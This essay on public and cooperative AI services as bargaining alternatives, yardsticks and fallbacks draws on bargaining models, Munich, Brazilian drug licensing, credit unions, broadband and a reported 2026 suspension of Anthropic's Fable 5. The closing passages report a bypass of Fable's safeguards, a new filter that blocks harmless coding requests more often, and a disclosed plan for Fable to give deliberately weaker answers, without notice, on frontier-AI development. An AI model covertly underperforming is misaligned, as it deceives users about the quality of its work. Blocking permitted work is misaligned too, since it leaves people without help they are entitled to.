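Which model fits depends largely on what the buyer receives while negotiations continue. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between a payoff the parties receive during an impasse and one they can get only by quitting. In a strike, for example, the disagreement payoffs are what the workers and the firm receive while the strike lasts. Nash's model, with the alternative as the disagreement payoff, therefore suits a university that already runs its own AI service and can keep using it during the negotiations. It also suits negotiations that an outside event might end at any moment, leaving the university with the alternative. The outside-option principle suits a university that would have to cancel its contract and migrate everyone before it got any benefit from the alternative.

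So a working service should be worth more in a negotiation than a plan for one, even if the plan describes an equally good service. In the example, the difference is 17.5, between prices of 55 and 37.5. The university has to weigh that against the cost of keeping the service running between negotiations.

The split also depends on patience. In the same family of models, a buyer that discounts the future twice as fast as the seller gets only a third of the gains, which would raise the price in the example from 60 to about 73 if the buyer had no alternative. A university whose contract expires on the first day of term is impatient in this sense. A stopgap service that lets it wait a few months could help it bargain, even if nobody would want to use the service permanently.

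I would not put much weight on the exact prices, and neither do the theorists.

Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes to the bargaining rules can change the outcome. If a buyer can walk out right after the seller refuses its offer, as it could by hanging up the telephone, many prices become possible. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, also find many possible prices when a seller can choose between two buyers. The principle predicts a single price, but without extra assumptions about behaviour the seller could get anything from half of the keener buyer's valuation to all of it. The roles are reversed when a buyer chooses between two suppliers, so an alternative might help the buyer more than the principle suggests.

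Both models describe negotiated contracts. Someone who pays a listed monthly price for a chatbot has nobody to bargain with, and benefits from a weaker alternative only if the company lowers the price because enough customers have left or seem likely to.

### Munich and Microsoft

In 2003 the city of Munich considered replacing Windows with Linux, an operating system that anyone can use and whose code is improved by volunteers around the world. Microsoft had asked for $36.6 million to upgrade the city's 14,000 desktop PCs. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, visited the mayor, and the company cut its price to $31.9 million and then to $23.7 million, 35% below the first offer, according to documents obtained by USA Today and reported in Linux Today's *Linux Took on Microsoft, and Won Big in Munich*. The council still chose Linux, at a price of $35.7 million, from IBM and the German distributor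 SuSE.

The discount is good evidence that a credible alternative can get a dominant supplier to lower its price, though 35% may overstate the effect. Microsoft's first price was an opening offer, which it might have reduced for any large customer. We also can't use the case to determine which of the two bargaining models is right, because Munich took its outside option, so the option was good enough to matter in both models.

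It is also odd that the talks failed. The council turned down an offer that was $12 million cheaper, so a majority must have thought that independence from Microsoft, or something else about Linux, was worth at least that much. Microsoft could supply copies of Windows at very little cost, so it should have been able to offer a still lower price. In the simple bargaining models, two sides who know each other's preferences always find such a deal. Real negotiators often don't know each other's preferences, and the council may have cared about things that a discount couldn't make up for.

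Microsoft offered such discounts selectively. Webster (2003), in *Microsoft Exec Took Aim at Linux Worldwide, Memo Reveals*, quotes a San Jose Mercury News report on an email from the company's head of sales. If Microsoft seemed likely to lose a deal with a government or large institution, managers could draw on a special fund to offer the software at a steep discount or for free. The outside-option principle would predict that a seller gives discounts to customers who might really leave and charges everyone else the usual price. A community-owned alternative could therefore give a few well-organised buyers considerable bargaining power without making much difference to anyone else.

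The alternative also cost money even though its software was free, because most of the price went on training and consulting instead of licences (Joel on Software, 2003). The same post compares Linux with the companies that challenged AT&T when the United States deregulated long-distance calls. Their service was terrible, but AT&T still had to lower its prices. That could happen under either bargaining model, but under the outside-option principle it requires enough customers to prefer a bad, cheap service to a good, expensive one.

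Munich's later experience is harder to interpret. Ubuntu's maker, which has an interest in the answer because it sells Linux support, puts the cost of the whole project at €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading the Microsoft software. In 2012 the mayor had claimed a smaller saving of over €4 million on licences, Silicon UK reported. The migration took nearly ten years. After a change of political leadership, the council voted in 2017 to return to Windows, at a cost of €49.3 million for 29,000 desktops, as part of an €89 million overhaul of the city's IT. According to a ZDNet report quoted on Slashdot, the council had kept running Linux and Windows side by side, and in 2020 a new coalition promised to prefer open-source software again "where it is technologically and financially possible".

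Running two systems is expensive, and it probably made Linux look worse than it would have on its own. It also kept a return to Windows possible. An outside option lasts only as long as someone pays to maintain it, and a public body can stop paying after the next election.

### Brazil and AIDS drugs

Brazil's negotiations over AIDS drugs are a closer parallel to public AI because a public body was going to supply the alternative. Since 1996 Brazilian law has guaranteed free treatment to people with HIV, so the government was a very large buyer. It also owned a drug laboratory, Farmanguinhos, which already made several older AIDS drugs that were unpatented in Brazil.

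In 2001 the health minister threatened to have Farmanguinhos copy patented drugs as well, under a compulsory licence, which allows production without the patent holder's consent. Merck cut the prices of two drugs by roughly 60%. Roche held out over a third, nelfinavir, until the minister announced that he would go ahead with a licence. The government expected the laboratory's version to cost about 40% less, and within days Roche agreed to a cut of about 40%. Roche matched the alternative and went no further, which is close to what the outside-option principle predicts.

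The threat did not always work. In 2007 Merck was charging Brazil about $1.59 a pill for efavirenz. Brazil asked for $0.65, the price Thailand was paying, and Merck offered about $1.10. Brazil issued the licence, but Farmanguinhos was not ready to make the drug and did not deliver its own version until 2009, so the government first bought the drug from Indian companies for about $0.45 a pill. Brazil had a good alternative to Merck in 2007 mainly because commercial manufacturers abroad could supply the drug.

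A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, so the patient loses almost nothing by switching, and the buyer's threat to switch depends only on price and law. A trailing AI model, however, is a different and usually weaker product. A government also can't easily order a copy of the better model, because a closed model's weights are secret, whereas a patent explains how to make a drug.

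### Cheap models that buyers leave on the shelf

Open-weight models have looked like a strong outside option for some time, but most buyers have not used them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hundreds of models and charges users for each request. They combined its prices and usage from May to September 2025 with public benchmark scores. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, and they scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Yet they handled only 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue.

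In some cases the closed model was both worse and more expensive. One of Alibaba's Qwen models beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

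To estimate what this costs buyers, they looked each week for an open model that was both cheaper and better than each closed one, and simulated moving all of the closed model's users to it. Average prices fell by about 70%, which would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025, when the market for this kind of access was an estimated $35.1 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and the percentage saved put the total between $20 billion and $48 billion.

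The $24.8 billion figure is best read as a rough measure of how much scores and prices leave out:

- OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less. Its users are probably more willing to switch than most, in which case buyers elsewhere are passing up even more.
- The simulation treats a model with a higher score as better for every job. A business may care more about reliability, tone or legal recourse if something goes wrong.
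- Closed developers would probably cut their prices if most of their customers started to leave, so some buyers would save money without moving.
- Buyers could get part of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, as the paper acknowledges.

Open models had already saved their users a much smaller amount, between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the whole market.

Buyers' bargaining power depends partly on why they stay with a model. If they have adapted their software to the way one model behaves, switching takes real work, and the alternative is worth less to them than its score suggests. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that mistakenly believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign operatives might intercept requests to a foreign-trained model even when it ran on local machines. A buyer who believes this won't threaten to leave,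 however good the alternative is. Correcting these mistakes and helping buyers migrate would increase their bargaining power, and a cooperative could do both without better models or training chips.

Nagle and Yue think open models have probably already forced closed developers to charge less, but they can't rule out other explanations, and prices within each model family hardly changed during their study. There is stronger evidence that hosts of open models compete with each other. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. A buyer who chooses an open model can therefore use one host's offer to bargain with another, which a buyer of a closed model can rarely do.

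### Open models' growing share

Use of open models on OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of the platform's own records, found that they reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, and described a balance of roughly 30% open and 70% closed. But by June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could assign to a named open or closed model.

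OpenRouter's figures for October 2026 show a similar pattern. Eight of the ten most-used models in one week came from companies that usually publish their weights: DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax, Tencent, Nvidia and Xiaomi. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, handled 14% of the top ten's tokens. OpenRouter also publishes shares of requests, which don't give extra weight to models that use more tokens per request. In the week beginning October 19, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%.

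These numbers show that many developers will leave closed models when switching is easy. On OpenRouter, a developer can switch by changing the model name in a request, whereas a hospital or a ministry might need a year. Many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't appear in the data.

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, and OpenRouter warns that its charts don't measure users or spending. Two of the top ten models in October were free versions. At the price ratio Nagle and Yue found in 2025, open models with a 69% share of tokens would bring in only about a quarter of the revenue. Closed developers can lose most of the traffic on a platform like this and still keep the highest-paying customers.

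### Two markets

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects this split to last. He thinks skilled users will always pay more for the best model because it makes them more productive, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents. He compares this to buying an iPhone when an Android phone would save money but come with many small annoyances. Closed developers can also design the model, the software around it and the servers together, which is hard with an open model that has to run everywhere.

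Open models would win a separate market for narrow, repetitive jobs inside businesses. Once a company finds a model that is good enough, it keeps it, because setting it up was expensive. Several suppliers compete at every stage, so prices stay close to cost. Lambert expects this market to take much longer to develop but eventually to be worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with revenue spread over many firms.

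The outside-option principle leads to a similar conclusion. For a programmer whose agent keeps getting more useful, the value of a frontier model rises from 100 to 200 and beyond, and an alternative worth 45 soon stops affecting the price. For a company that sorts invoices, the best model may never be worth much more than an adequate one, so the alternative keeps holding the price down. The same organisation can have strong bargaining power when it buys AI for its help desk and almost none when it buys AI for its software engineers.

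Lambert's claim that skilled users will *always* pay for the best goes further than the evidence supports. They will pay only if further improvements are useful to them, which may not be true for every kind of skilled work. But he is probably right about the next few years in programming, where a slightly more reliable agent can finish much longer tasks.

### Who supplies the alternative

Companies made almost all of the models that give buyers this bargaining power. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data came from a company rather than a university, a non-profit or an individual. The top ten in Aubakirova and colleagues' ranking of open-model developers were also all companies. From November 2024 to November 2025, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama 4.0 trillion.

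OpenAI and Google are both on that list, so part of the alternative to the frontier companies comes from those companies themselves. They have little reason to release an open model good enough to threaten their best products. DeepSeek and Alibaba have more reason to undercut them, but customers have no vote on what either company releases next.

Models that public bodies train would be a much weaker threat on their own. Apertus costs the developer of Zurich's city chatbot about four times as much per token as a small OpenAI model and gives fewer good answers. A buyer with only those two choices can't credibly threaten to switch to Apertus unless it highly values open training data or public control. Munich's council valued independence highly, so a buyer can have such a preference, but a supplier will not cut its price for a buyer who is unlikely to act on it.

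A community-owned service can still make a company's open model more useful as an outside option. It can run the model under rules its members trust, help them migrate and handle the legal questions. If this reduces a buyer's running and switching costs by 10, the alternative in the original example is worth 55 instead of 45. Under the outside-option principle, the frontier price falls from 55 to 45, so the buyer gets the whole benefit. If the alternative had been worth only 25, the same improvement would not have changed the price. Where sixteen commercial hosts already offer the same model, a cooperative's contribution is only the improvement it makes on what they offer.

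### Buying together

Most universities could not build a good alternative alone. Schneider proposes that they share one through an academic inference cooperative. The member institutions would elect a board, which would hire managers to run open-weight models for all of them at cost. Each campus would set its own policies and default instructions for the models. The cooperative would rent servers at first, so its costs would grow with use, and might later own data centres. Schneider's closest precedent is OCLC, a cooperative that serves academic libraries, although he is not impressed by its governance.

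This is joint provision of a service, which differs from a group of universities negotiating one contract with OpenAI. Sharing a service could still improve each member's bargaining position with OpenAI, mainly by spreading fixed costs. Suppose the service is worth 75 to each university and costs 20 per member to run, plus 100 in shared fixed costs. With four members, each gets 75 − 20 − 25 = 30. That is less than the 40 it would get from a frontier company if it had no alternative, so under the outside-option principle the cooperative doesn't affect the price. With seven members, each gets about 41, which is just enough to lower the price. With ten, each gets 45 and the frontier price falls to 55, as in the original example.

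A frontier company could respond by offering some members lower prices to leave the cooperative, much as Microsoft's fund let its managers offer special prices to customers who might leave. If the company sold to all ten universities at 55, it would receive 550. Suppose it instead offers four of them long contracts at 50. The remaining six can no longer run the cooperative cheaply enough for it to be a credible alternative, so they pay 60, and the company receives 560. The four pay less than they would have if everyone had stayed, and the six pay more. Members could protect themselves by committing to the cooperative for several years before they talk to any company.

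If the members want the cooperative only as a threat and all ten sign with the frontier company at 55, nobody will be paying for the service that got them the discount, and it may be gone at the next renewal. Each university would also prefer the others to pay for it. To keep it running, the members would need to pay a standing fee or move some of their work to it permanently. Routine work would be the obvious choice, because a trailing model is at the least disadvantage there.

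It is still unclear whether the service would be cheap enough. In Schneider's financial models, it costs no more per user than recent university deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but AI tools generated the models and he says he "cannot fully stand behind" them. He bases his confidence more on existing inference businesses and his experience advising cooperatives.

Liability could also reduce the service's value to its members. If a chatbot gives a student dangerous advice, a university that bought it from a company can try to hold the company responsible. A cooperative's members would carry more of that risk themselves. Schneider suggests that they could share it, or restrict the service to approved uses. Restrictions would make the service safer, but a university that can use it only for approved projects can't credibly threaten to move all its students to it.

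## Whether a small non-profit rival disciplines larger firms

A public or cooperative service can also put pressure on a big company by giving people a provider to compare it with. Economists call this yardstick competition. It requires a comparable provider whose costs and conduct outsiders can see. If a town knows what a neighboring town's public water company spends per household, it can tell whether its own private supplier is charging too much.

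A small non-profit rival can discipline larger firms as an outside option, because buyers can threaten to switch to it. It can also serve as a yardstick, providing information and an example that can help even people who are unable to switch. But a yardstick only helps if someone acts on the information, such as a regulator who caps a price, a journalist who embarrasses a company, or a competitor that copies a better method. Otherwise, people learn that they are overpaying but get no relief.

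### Farm cooperatives and public power

The economist Edwin Nourse gave the best-known account of cooperatives as a yardstick in a 1945 lecture. *An Interpretation of the Competitive Yardstick Model Using Critical Discourse Analysis* (Hogeland, 2007) reprints the main passage. Nourse wanted a farm cooperative to be a "pilot plant" and a "yardstick". Farmers would move into processing or distribution where companies served them badly or charged too much, and show that someone could do the work better. They would then keep a modest operation going so that the companies did not return to their old practices, or even close it once the companies were competing with each other. Nourse's contemporary Aaron Sapiro, a lawyer, instead wanted cooperatives to control as much of each crop as they could and use that control to bargain.

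A cooperative with a small market share is not a failure by Nourse's standard. But Nourse also expected the cooperative to be highly efficient and to demonstrate a superior method, which an AI provider behind the frontier may not have. Hogeland cites Coffey, who questioned the model in 1992 because cooperatives had fallen behind investor-owned firms in meatpacking, seed and grain marketing. Trying to keep up was also risky. Farmland Industries, the largest cooperative in the United States, went bankrupt in 2002, partly because it had expanded too far.

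The most famous public yardstick was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor river valley in the American South. Franklin Roosevelt had argued during the 1932 election campaign that government power plants would give the public a yardstick for private electricity prices. The TVA sold cheap power, and private utilities objected that the comparison was unfair. The TVA had access to federal money and did not pay ordinary taxes. It could also charge part of the cost of a dam to flood control and navigation instead of electricity. There is no single correct way to divide the cost of a dam among these three purposes, so the dispute over the true cost of TVA power could continue indefinitely.

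Similar objections come up wherever a non-profit competes with companies. US credit unions, which are non-profit banks owned by their members, pay no federal income tax. The Tax Foundation values the exemption at 0.5 percentage points and finds that at least 0.33 points go into the credit unions' own capital, which leaves at most 0.17 points for better rates or higher running costs. The Benton Institute's *The Impact of Government-Owned Broadband Networks on Private Investment and Consumer Welfare* summarises a study's claim that subsidised city networks drive out unsubsidised competitors.

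A subsidized model can still be a useful yardstick for costs if outsiders can see how large the subsidy is. The Apertus team disclosed its GPU-hours, so a critic can price them at commercial rates to estimate what the computing would have cost without the subsidy. Outsiders can't make that estimate for a closed model whose developer doesn't publish its GPU-hours.

### How a small rival can lower everyone's price

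A mixed oligopoly is a market in which a few profit-seeking firms compete with a public or member-owned one. A rival that does not maximise profit can lower prices for everyone in such a market, even with a small share of it.

Suppose that 100 − P people will buy an AI service at price P, and that one company can serve each of them at a cost of 20. Without a rival, the company makes the most profit by charging 60. It gets 40 customers and earns 40 on each.

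Suppose a cooperative now enters the market. Its first user costs 20 to serve, and each further user costs 4 more than the last because it has to rent extra machines. It keeps taking users until the price only just covers the cost of the next one, and puts any surplus into reserves. (A profit-seeking rival might stop earlier to keep the price up.) A high price would now send people to the cooperative, so the company's best price is 52. The company still has 40 customers, and the cooperative has 8. The cooperative has lowered the price by 13% for everyone with only a sixth of the market.

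Suppose instead that the cooperative's costs are 20 higher for every user, or that its model is weaker and people will pay 20 less for it. In either case it can't attract anyone until the company charges more than 40. The company's best price rises to 54, and the cooperative's share falls to 8%.

| Company price above which the cooperative attracts users | Company's best price | Cooperative's share |
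|---|---|---|
| No cooperative | 60 | none |
| 20 | 52 | 17% |
| 40 | 54 | 8% |
| 58 | 58 | 0% |
| 60 or more | 60 | 0% |

In the fourth row the cooperative has no users, but the company still charges 58 instead of 60 to keep it out. This is the standby capacity Nourse had in mind. It works only if the cooperative could start serving people soon after the company raised its price. If the cooperative were slightly more expensive or slightly worse, it would have no effect.

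Feinberg's *The determinants of bank rates in local consumer lending markets* applies a model of this kind to credit unions, treating them as small suppliers that take the market price as given. Banks' profit margins fall as credit unions gain market share and as they become more ready to expand. The effect is larger where two banks dominate the market.

In the model, the price falls because some customers would otherwise leave, even if nobody learns anything from the cooperative's accounts, so the cooperative doesn't have to be a yardstick in the strict sense. Most studies of real markets show whether a small non-profit affects larger firms, but not whether it does so by example or by taking customers.

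### Credit unions and bank rates

Credit unions are probably the best real-world test because they are small, member-owned and operate alongside banks in thousands of places. *The Competitive Role Of Credit Unions In Small Local Financial Services Markets* (Feinberg, 2001) analysed about 1,000 observations of small US markets and concluded that credit unions play a significant role in disciplining banks. They did not need a large market share to do this, as the Filene Research Institute studied up to 90 small markets and found that their average share of deposits was 9%.

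Two studies linked credit unions to lower bank rates, but on different kinds of loans. In the 2001 study, banks charged less for new-car loans where credit unions had a larger share, but that share had no clear link to rates on unsecured loans. A later study that Feinberg co-wrote compared states by how freely credit unions could admit members. According to CU Times' *Liberal FOM Rules Have Little Impact on Banks* (2003), banks in states with looser rules charged lower rates on unsecured loans but almost the same rates on car loans. Both results could be right, because the first study measured the credit unions already in a market and the second measured how easily they could grow. Still, if credit unions strongly disciplined banks, the two studies would probably agree on at least one kind of loan.

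The effects are also small. Hannan (2002), in *The Impact of Credit Unions on the Rates Offered for Retail Deposits*, studied the deposit rates paid by about 245 banks and savings institutions in some 80 large metropolitan areas in 1998. Where credit-union membership was one standard deviation higher, these institutions paid 11 basis points more on two kinds of account, or an extra $11 a year on $10,000. Hannan tested three measures of credit-union presence on three products. All nine results pointed in the expected direction, but only five were statistically significant. Hannan gives reasons to think the results understate the effect, including the lack of highly concentrated markets in the sample. An earlier study by Hannan, of 412 Pennsylvania banks in 1971, found no significant effect.

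*Research highlights the credit union difference*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, cites a more recent study in which banks charged 1% less for car loans for every 10% more that credit unions held in deposits. If that means 1% of the interest rate, a 7% rate would fall to 6.93%.

All of these studies compare places with more and fewer credit unions, and those places may differ in other ways. *Credit Union Expansions* (Chen, Ramcharan and colleagues, 2025) uses a better test. In 2017 a US regulator let federally chartered credit unions recruit members more widely, while the rules for banks and state-chartered credit unions stayed the same. The paper compares areas where federal credit unions already did a lot of mortgage business with areas where they did little, before and after the change.

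Small banks competed with credit unions by offering better rates. In a county where federal credit unions had half of the mortgage applications, small banks paid about 22 basis points more on a one-year savings product than in a county where credit unions had none. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets barely responded. On mortgages sold to government-sponsored companies, small banks in areas with many credit unions cut their rates by about 1 basis point, while the largest banks' rates rose by half a basis point. The largest banks also became more likely to close branches in those areas.

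Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to local knowledge. Small banks know their borrowers and can compete for them, while a national bank can make its money elsewhere. That explanation doesn't apply directly to AI, because OpenAI's models work much the same way in every town. But the finding still gives less reason to hope that a community-owned service will discipline the very largest companies, because the competitive pressure in this case fell on the middle of the market.

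A non-profit can leave the larger firms' customers worse off. Shahidinejad, Stillerman and van Rijn (2025), in *Non-Profits, Competition, and Risk Segmentation in Consumer Lending Markets*, studied car loans after large bank mergers. Where mergers made the local market much more concentrated, banks raised their rates by 8 basis points and credit unions cut theirs by 16. Defaults then rose at banks and fell at credit unions. Safer borrowers probably moved to credit unions for the lower rates, leaving banks with riskier customers who cost more to serve. The evidence on mergers is mixed, however. America's Credit Unions describes another study in which banks cut their rates after merging if enough credit unions were nearby.

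### City-owned broadband

The evidence from broadband is more discouraging on quality. A cable company that faces a city-owned network might upgrade to keep its customers, or it might upgrade less because it expects to lose some of them anyway, so each improvement would bring in less money.

Landgraf (2020) tested this by comparing US cities with and without a city-owned electric utility. Owning a utility makes it easier for a city to start a broadband network. Private cable and telephone companies offered lower top speeds in cities with such a utility. The difference disappeared in states whose laws make it hard for cities to enter the market, which suggests that the prospect of public competition caused it. The credit-union studies would lead one to expect the opposite.

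In *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*, Zou (2025) built a model from 2015–2019 data on the Boston area and simulated a city-owned fibre network there. In the simulation, fibre reached 10% more households, but the dominant cable company cut its spending on upgrades by 10% and its speeds by 11%. Consumers as a whole were worse off, especially those on low incomes. In the real data, average prices were $1.29 lower and average speeds 78 megabits per second higher when private competitors entered neighbourhoods. The simulated city network lowered quality partly because it prioritised reaching more households over upgrading its lines.

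Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out*, also finds that city networks displace more private fibre than they prompt companies to build, but reaches a different conclusion about consumers. In Wilson's model, a ban on city networks would cost consumers and cities $27 billion over ten years and raise private companies' profits by $23 billion. A public network can therefore be worth having even if it reduces private investment, because people can use it.

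Supporters of municipal broadband point to Chattanooga, Tennessee. Community Networks' *Municipal Broadband Leaves Big National ISPs in the Dust, Report Finds* quotes a study that credits the city's network with lowering prices and pushing competitors to improve. But Chattanooga is one of the movement's favourite successes, and one such case is weak evidence about the typical city.

Today's public AI models are too small to affect how much frontier companies invest. A multinational laboratory on the scale of the "Airbus for AI" proposal might affect their investment if it took enough of their customers. People who want better AI soon would see lower investment as a drawback, but people who think the companies are racing too fast might welcome it.

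### Firefox

The web browser Firefox, owned by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, influenced its larger rivals. When it came out in 2004, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market, and Microsoft had largely stopped improving it. Firefox offered tabs, blocked pop-up advertisements and followed open web standards more closely. Microsoft added tabs to Internet Explorer in a new version released in 2006.

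Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, agree that Firefox drove the browser market forward, but note that it is still highly concentrated. Google's Chrome replaced Internet Explorer as the dominant browser, and Firefox lost most of the users it had won. They make a similar point about Android, Google's mobile operating system. Its code is open source, but Google keeps much control over it and has faced antitrust cases in several countries.

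Firefox succeeded as a yardstick, because it improved browsers even for people who never installed it. But it did not stop one company from dominating the market, and it could not prevent a richer company from taking the lead. For most of its history it has also depended on money from Google, which pays to be its default search engine.

Firefox is a poor precedent for a trailing AI model because it was better than Internet Explorer, the market leader, when it had the most influence. Microsoft had neglected Internet Explorer for years. Frontier AI companies release a new model every couple of months, so a public project is unlikely to get a similar chance to pull ahead in general capability. It has a better chance in areas the companies have neglected or chosen not to pursue.

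### What a trailing AI model can demonstrate

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the yardstick argument for AI in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, published on his blog, Schneier on Security. He wants the US government to fund AI models and offer them to everyone as a public option. Companies could still build their own, but he thinks the public models would set an "implicit standard" for price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat to compete. The government's main contribution would be to open design decisions to the public, such as whether to train on copyrighted work. The essay offers no evidence that companies would respond, so price, quality and ethical practice each need separate examination.

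A small non-profit rival is least likely to discipline larger firms on quality, because a standard they all already exceed puts no pressure on them. The public model Apertus trails even the small models that Google and Alibaba give away. Public models could still set a standard in areas that large firms neglect, such as speech recognition for languages with fewer speakers.

A cooperative that runs an open-weight model could publish what it spends on chips, electricity and staff for each request. Its members could then judge whether another host of the same model was overcharging. This would be only modestly useful, since competition among hosts probably keeps their prices close to cost already.

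The comparison is much looser for a closed model. OpenAI's prices have to cover training as well as inference, while the cooperative gets its model free because DeepSeek paid to train it. OpenAI could fairly make the same complaint that the utilities made about the TVA. A public body that trains its own model avoids this problem, but its model may cost more to use. Apertus currently costs Zurich's chatbot developer more than a small OpenAI model does, so the comparison favors OpenAI.

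Even a price comparison that shows customers are overpaying may not change much if they can't act on it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that software developers become tied to the interface through which they use a closed model. When OpenAI changed how developers reached GPT-3.5, the owners of hundreds of applications faced a costly migration. They would need a regulator or a cheaper way to switch, as well as proof that they were overpaying.

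Schneier's argument is strongest on companies' conduct, because a model behind the frontier can still show that a practice is possible. If a company says that nobody can document a large model's training data or honour website owners' opt-outs, Apertus is a counterexample to either claim. A regulator drafting a disclosure rule could cite Apertus without claiming that it is a good substitute for ChatGPT.

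A company could reply that Apertus is weak because its developers were so careful. Excluding websites that opted out may partly explain the weakness, but this is a poor argument against disclosure, because Olmo's developers also publish their training data and Olmo is far better than Apertus at mathematics. Measuring how much excluding those websites weakens a model would require training two models that differ only in whether their data includes them. A public laboratory would be well placed to run that experiment and publish the result, and it would not need a frontier model to do so. The result would be informative but not final, because the effect might differ in a much larger model.

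A cooperative can also show that a chatbot works, and is affordable to run, without storing its users' conversations or training on them. But it can't show that a developer could stay at the frontier without that data. Companies that train models use conversations to improve the next one, while a cooperative that downloads its models instead of training them gives up nothing by not using them.

Sorting is also a risk, as with the car loans. If the people who care most about privacy all move to a cooperative, the company's remaining customers are the ones least likely to complain. The company then has less reason to change its terms, unless so many people leave that it wants them back. The cooperative is most useful as a yardstick when some people who care about privacy stay with the company and can point to the alternative.

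There is no clear case yet of a community-owned model changing how a large AI developer behaves. Schneier gives none, and neither do Slater and Masiello. The nearest candidate is OpenAI's release of open-weight language models in August 2025, its first in several years. It came a few months after DeepSeek's R1 had attracted enormous attention, and competition from R1 may well have contributed. But DeepSeek is a company whose model was close to the frontier, so this would be evidence that commercial competition can influence large developers, not that a trailing community project can.

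Developers of a trailing model can show larger firms much less about safety at the frontier. Developers of the most capable models have to decide how to test for abilities that no earlier model had, who should get access first, and how to stop thieves from copying the weights. Testing a model that can't plan a serious cyberattack gives little indication of how to test one that can. A project that publishes its weights also can't set an example in protecting them. Public researchers can still develop testing methods on open models, and some of those methods may work on stronger ones, but only the companies and outsiders they give access to can find out which.

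## Shared AI services as a fallback, and the suppliers they depend on

A fallback is a service that keeps essential work going when a supplier withdraws, raises its prices or changes its terms. A buyer can use an outside option to negotiate a discount without ever switching to it, but a fallback has to be able to take over the work. A hospital that loses its AI supplier needs a replacement that afternoon, with enough capacity for all its staff at once.

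The fallback also has to survive whatever stopped the main service. Suppose the main service is down 1% of the time and the fallback 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If half of the main service's failures also stop the fallback, perhaps because both rent machines from the same company, the figure rises to 0.55%, or two days a year. Even if the fallback never failed for any other reason, both would be down 0.5% of the time. An unreliable but independent service can therefore be a better fallback than a reliable one that shares a supplier with the main service.

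### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under US export rules, giving access to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

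Customers had almost no warning. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m. He received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, so the easiest fallback for most customers was another model from the same supplier.

Open-weight models were another possibility, and The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) suggests four, all from companies (Cohere, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi). Switching was easy for programmers because their tools could already send requests to any of these models, so a team only had to change an address. But Cohere's model, which runs on a single Nvidia chip, scored 27.6 on Artificial Analysis's index, about half the score of the best open-weight models. Moonshot's takes up about 595 gigabytes and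 needs a server with several chips. Zhipu had not yet published its model's weights.

The New Stack doesn't report how many companies switched. OpenRouter's figures don't show how many did so because of the shutdown, since its users were already moving to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made the platform's four most-used models in the week of the order. By mid-July, Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American firms processed there, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Low prices contributed to that share, and the shutdown may have too.

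The shutdown was a fairly mild test of fallbacks. Fable was three days old, so few organisations can have built anything essential on it, and slightly older models remained available. Losing every model from one country would be a harder test. There was a hint of this in June, when the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A customer who had planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's would have been unable to switch.

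The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models. Fable returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the reported method of bypassing the safeguards more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

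### Weaker answers without notice

Fable had already caused a different dispute in its first two days. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure. Users would see no sign of this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. For risky questions about biology or cybersecurity, Fable openly switched to a weaker model instead.

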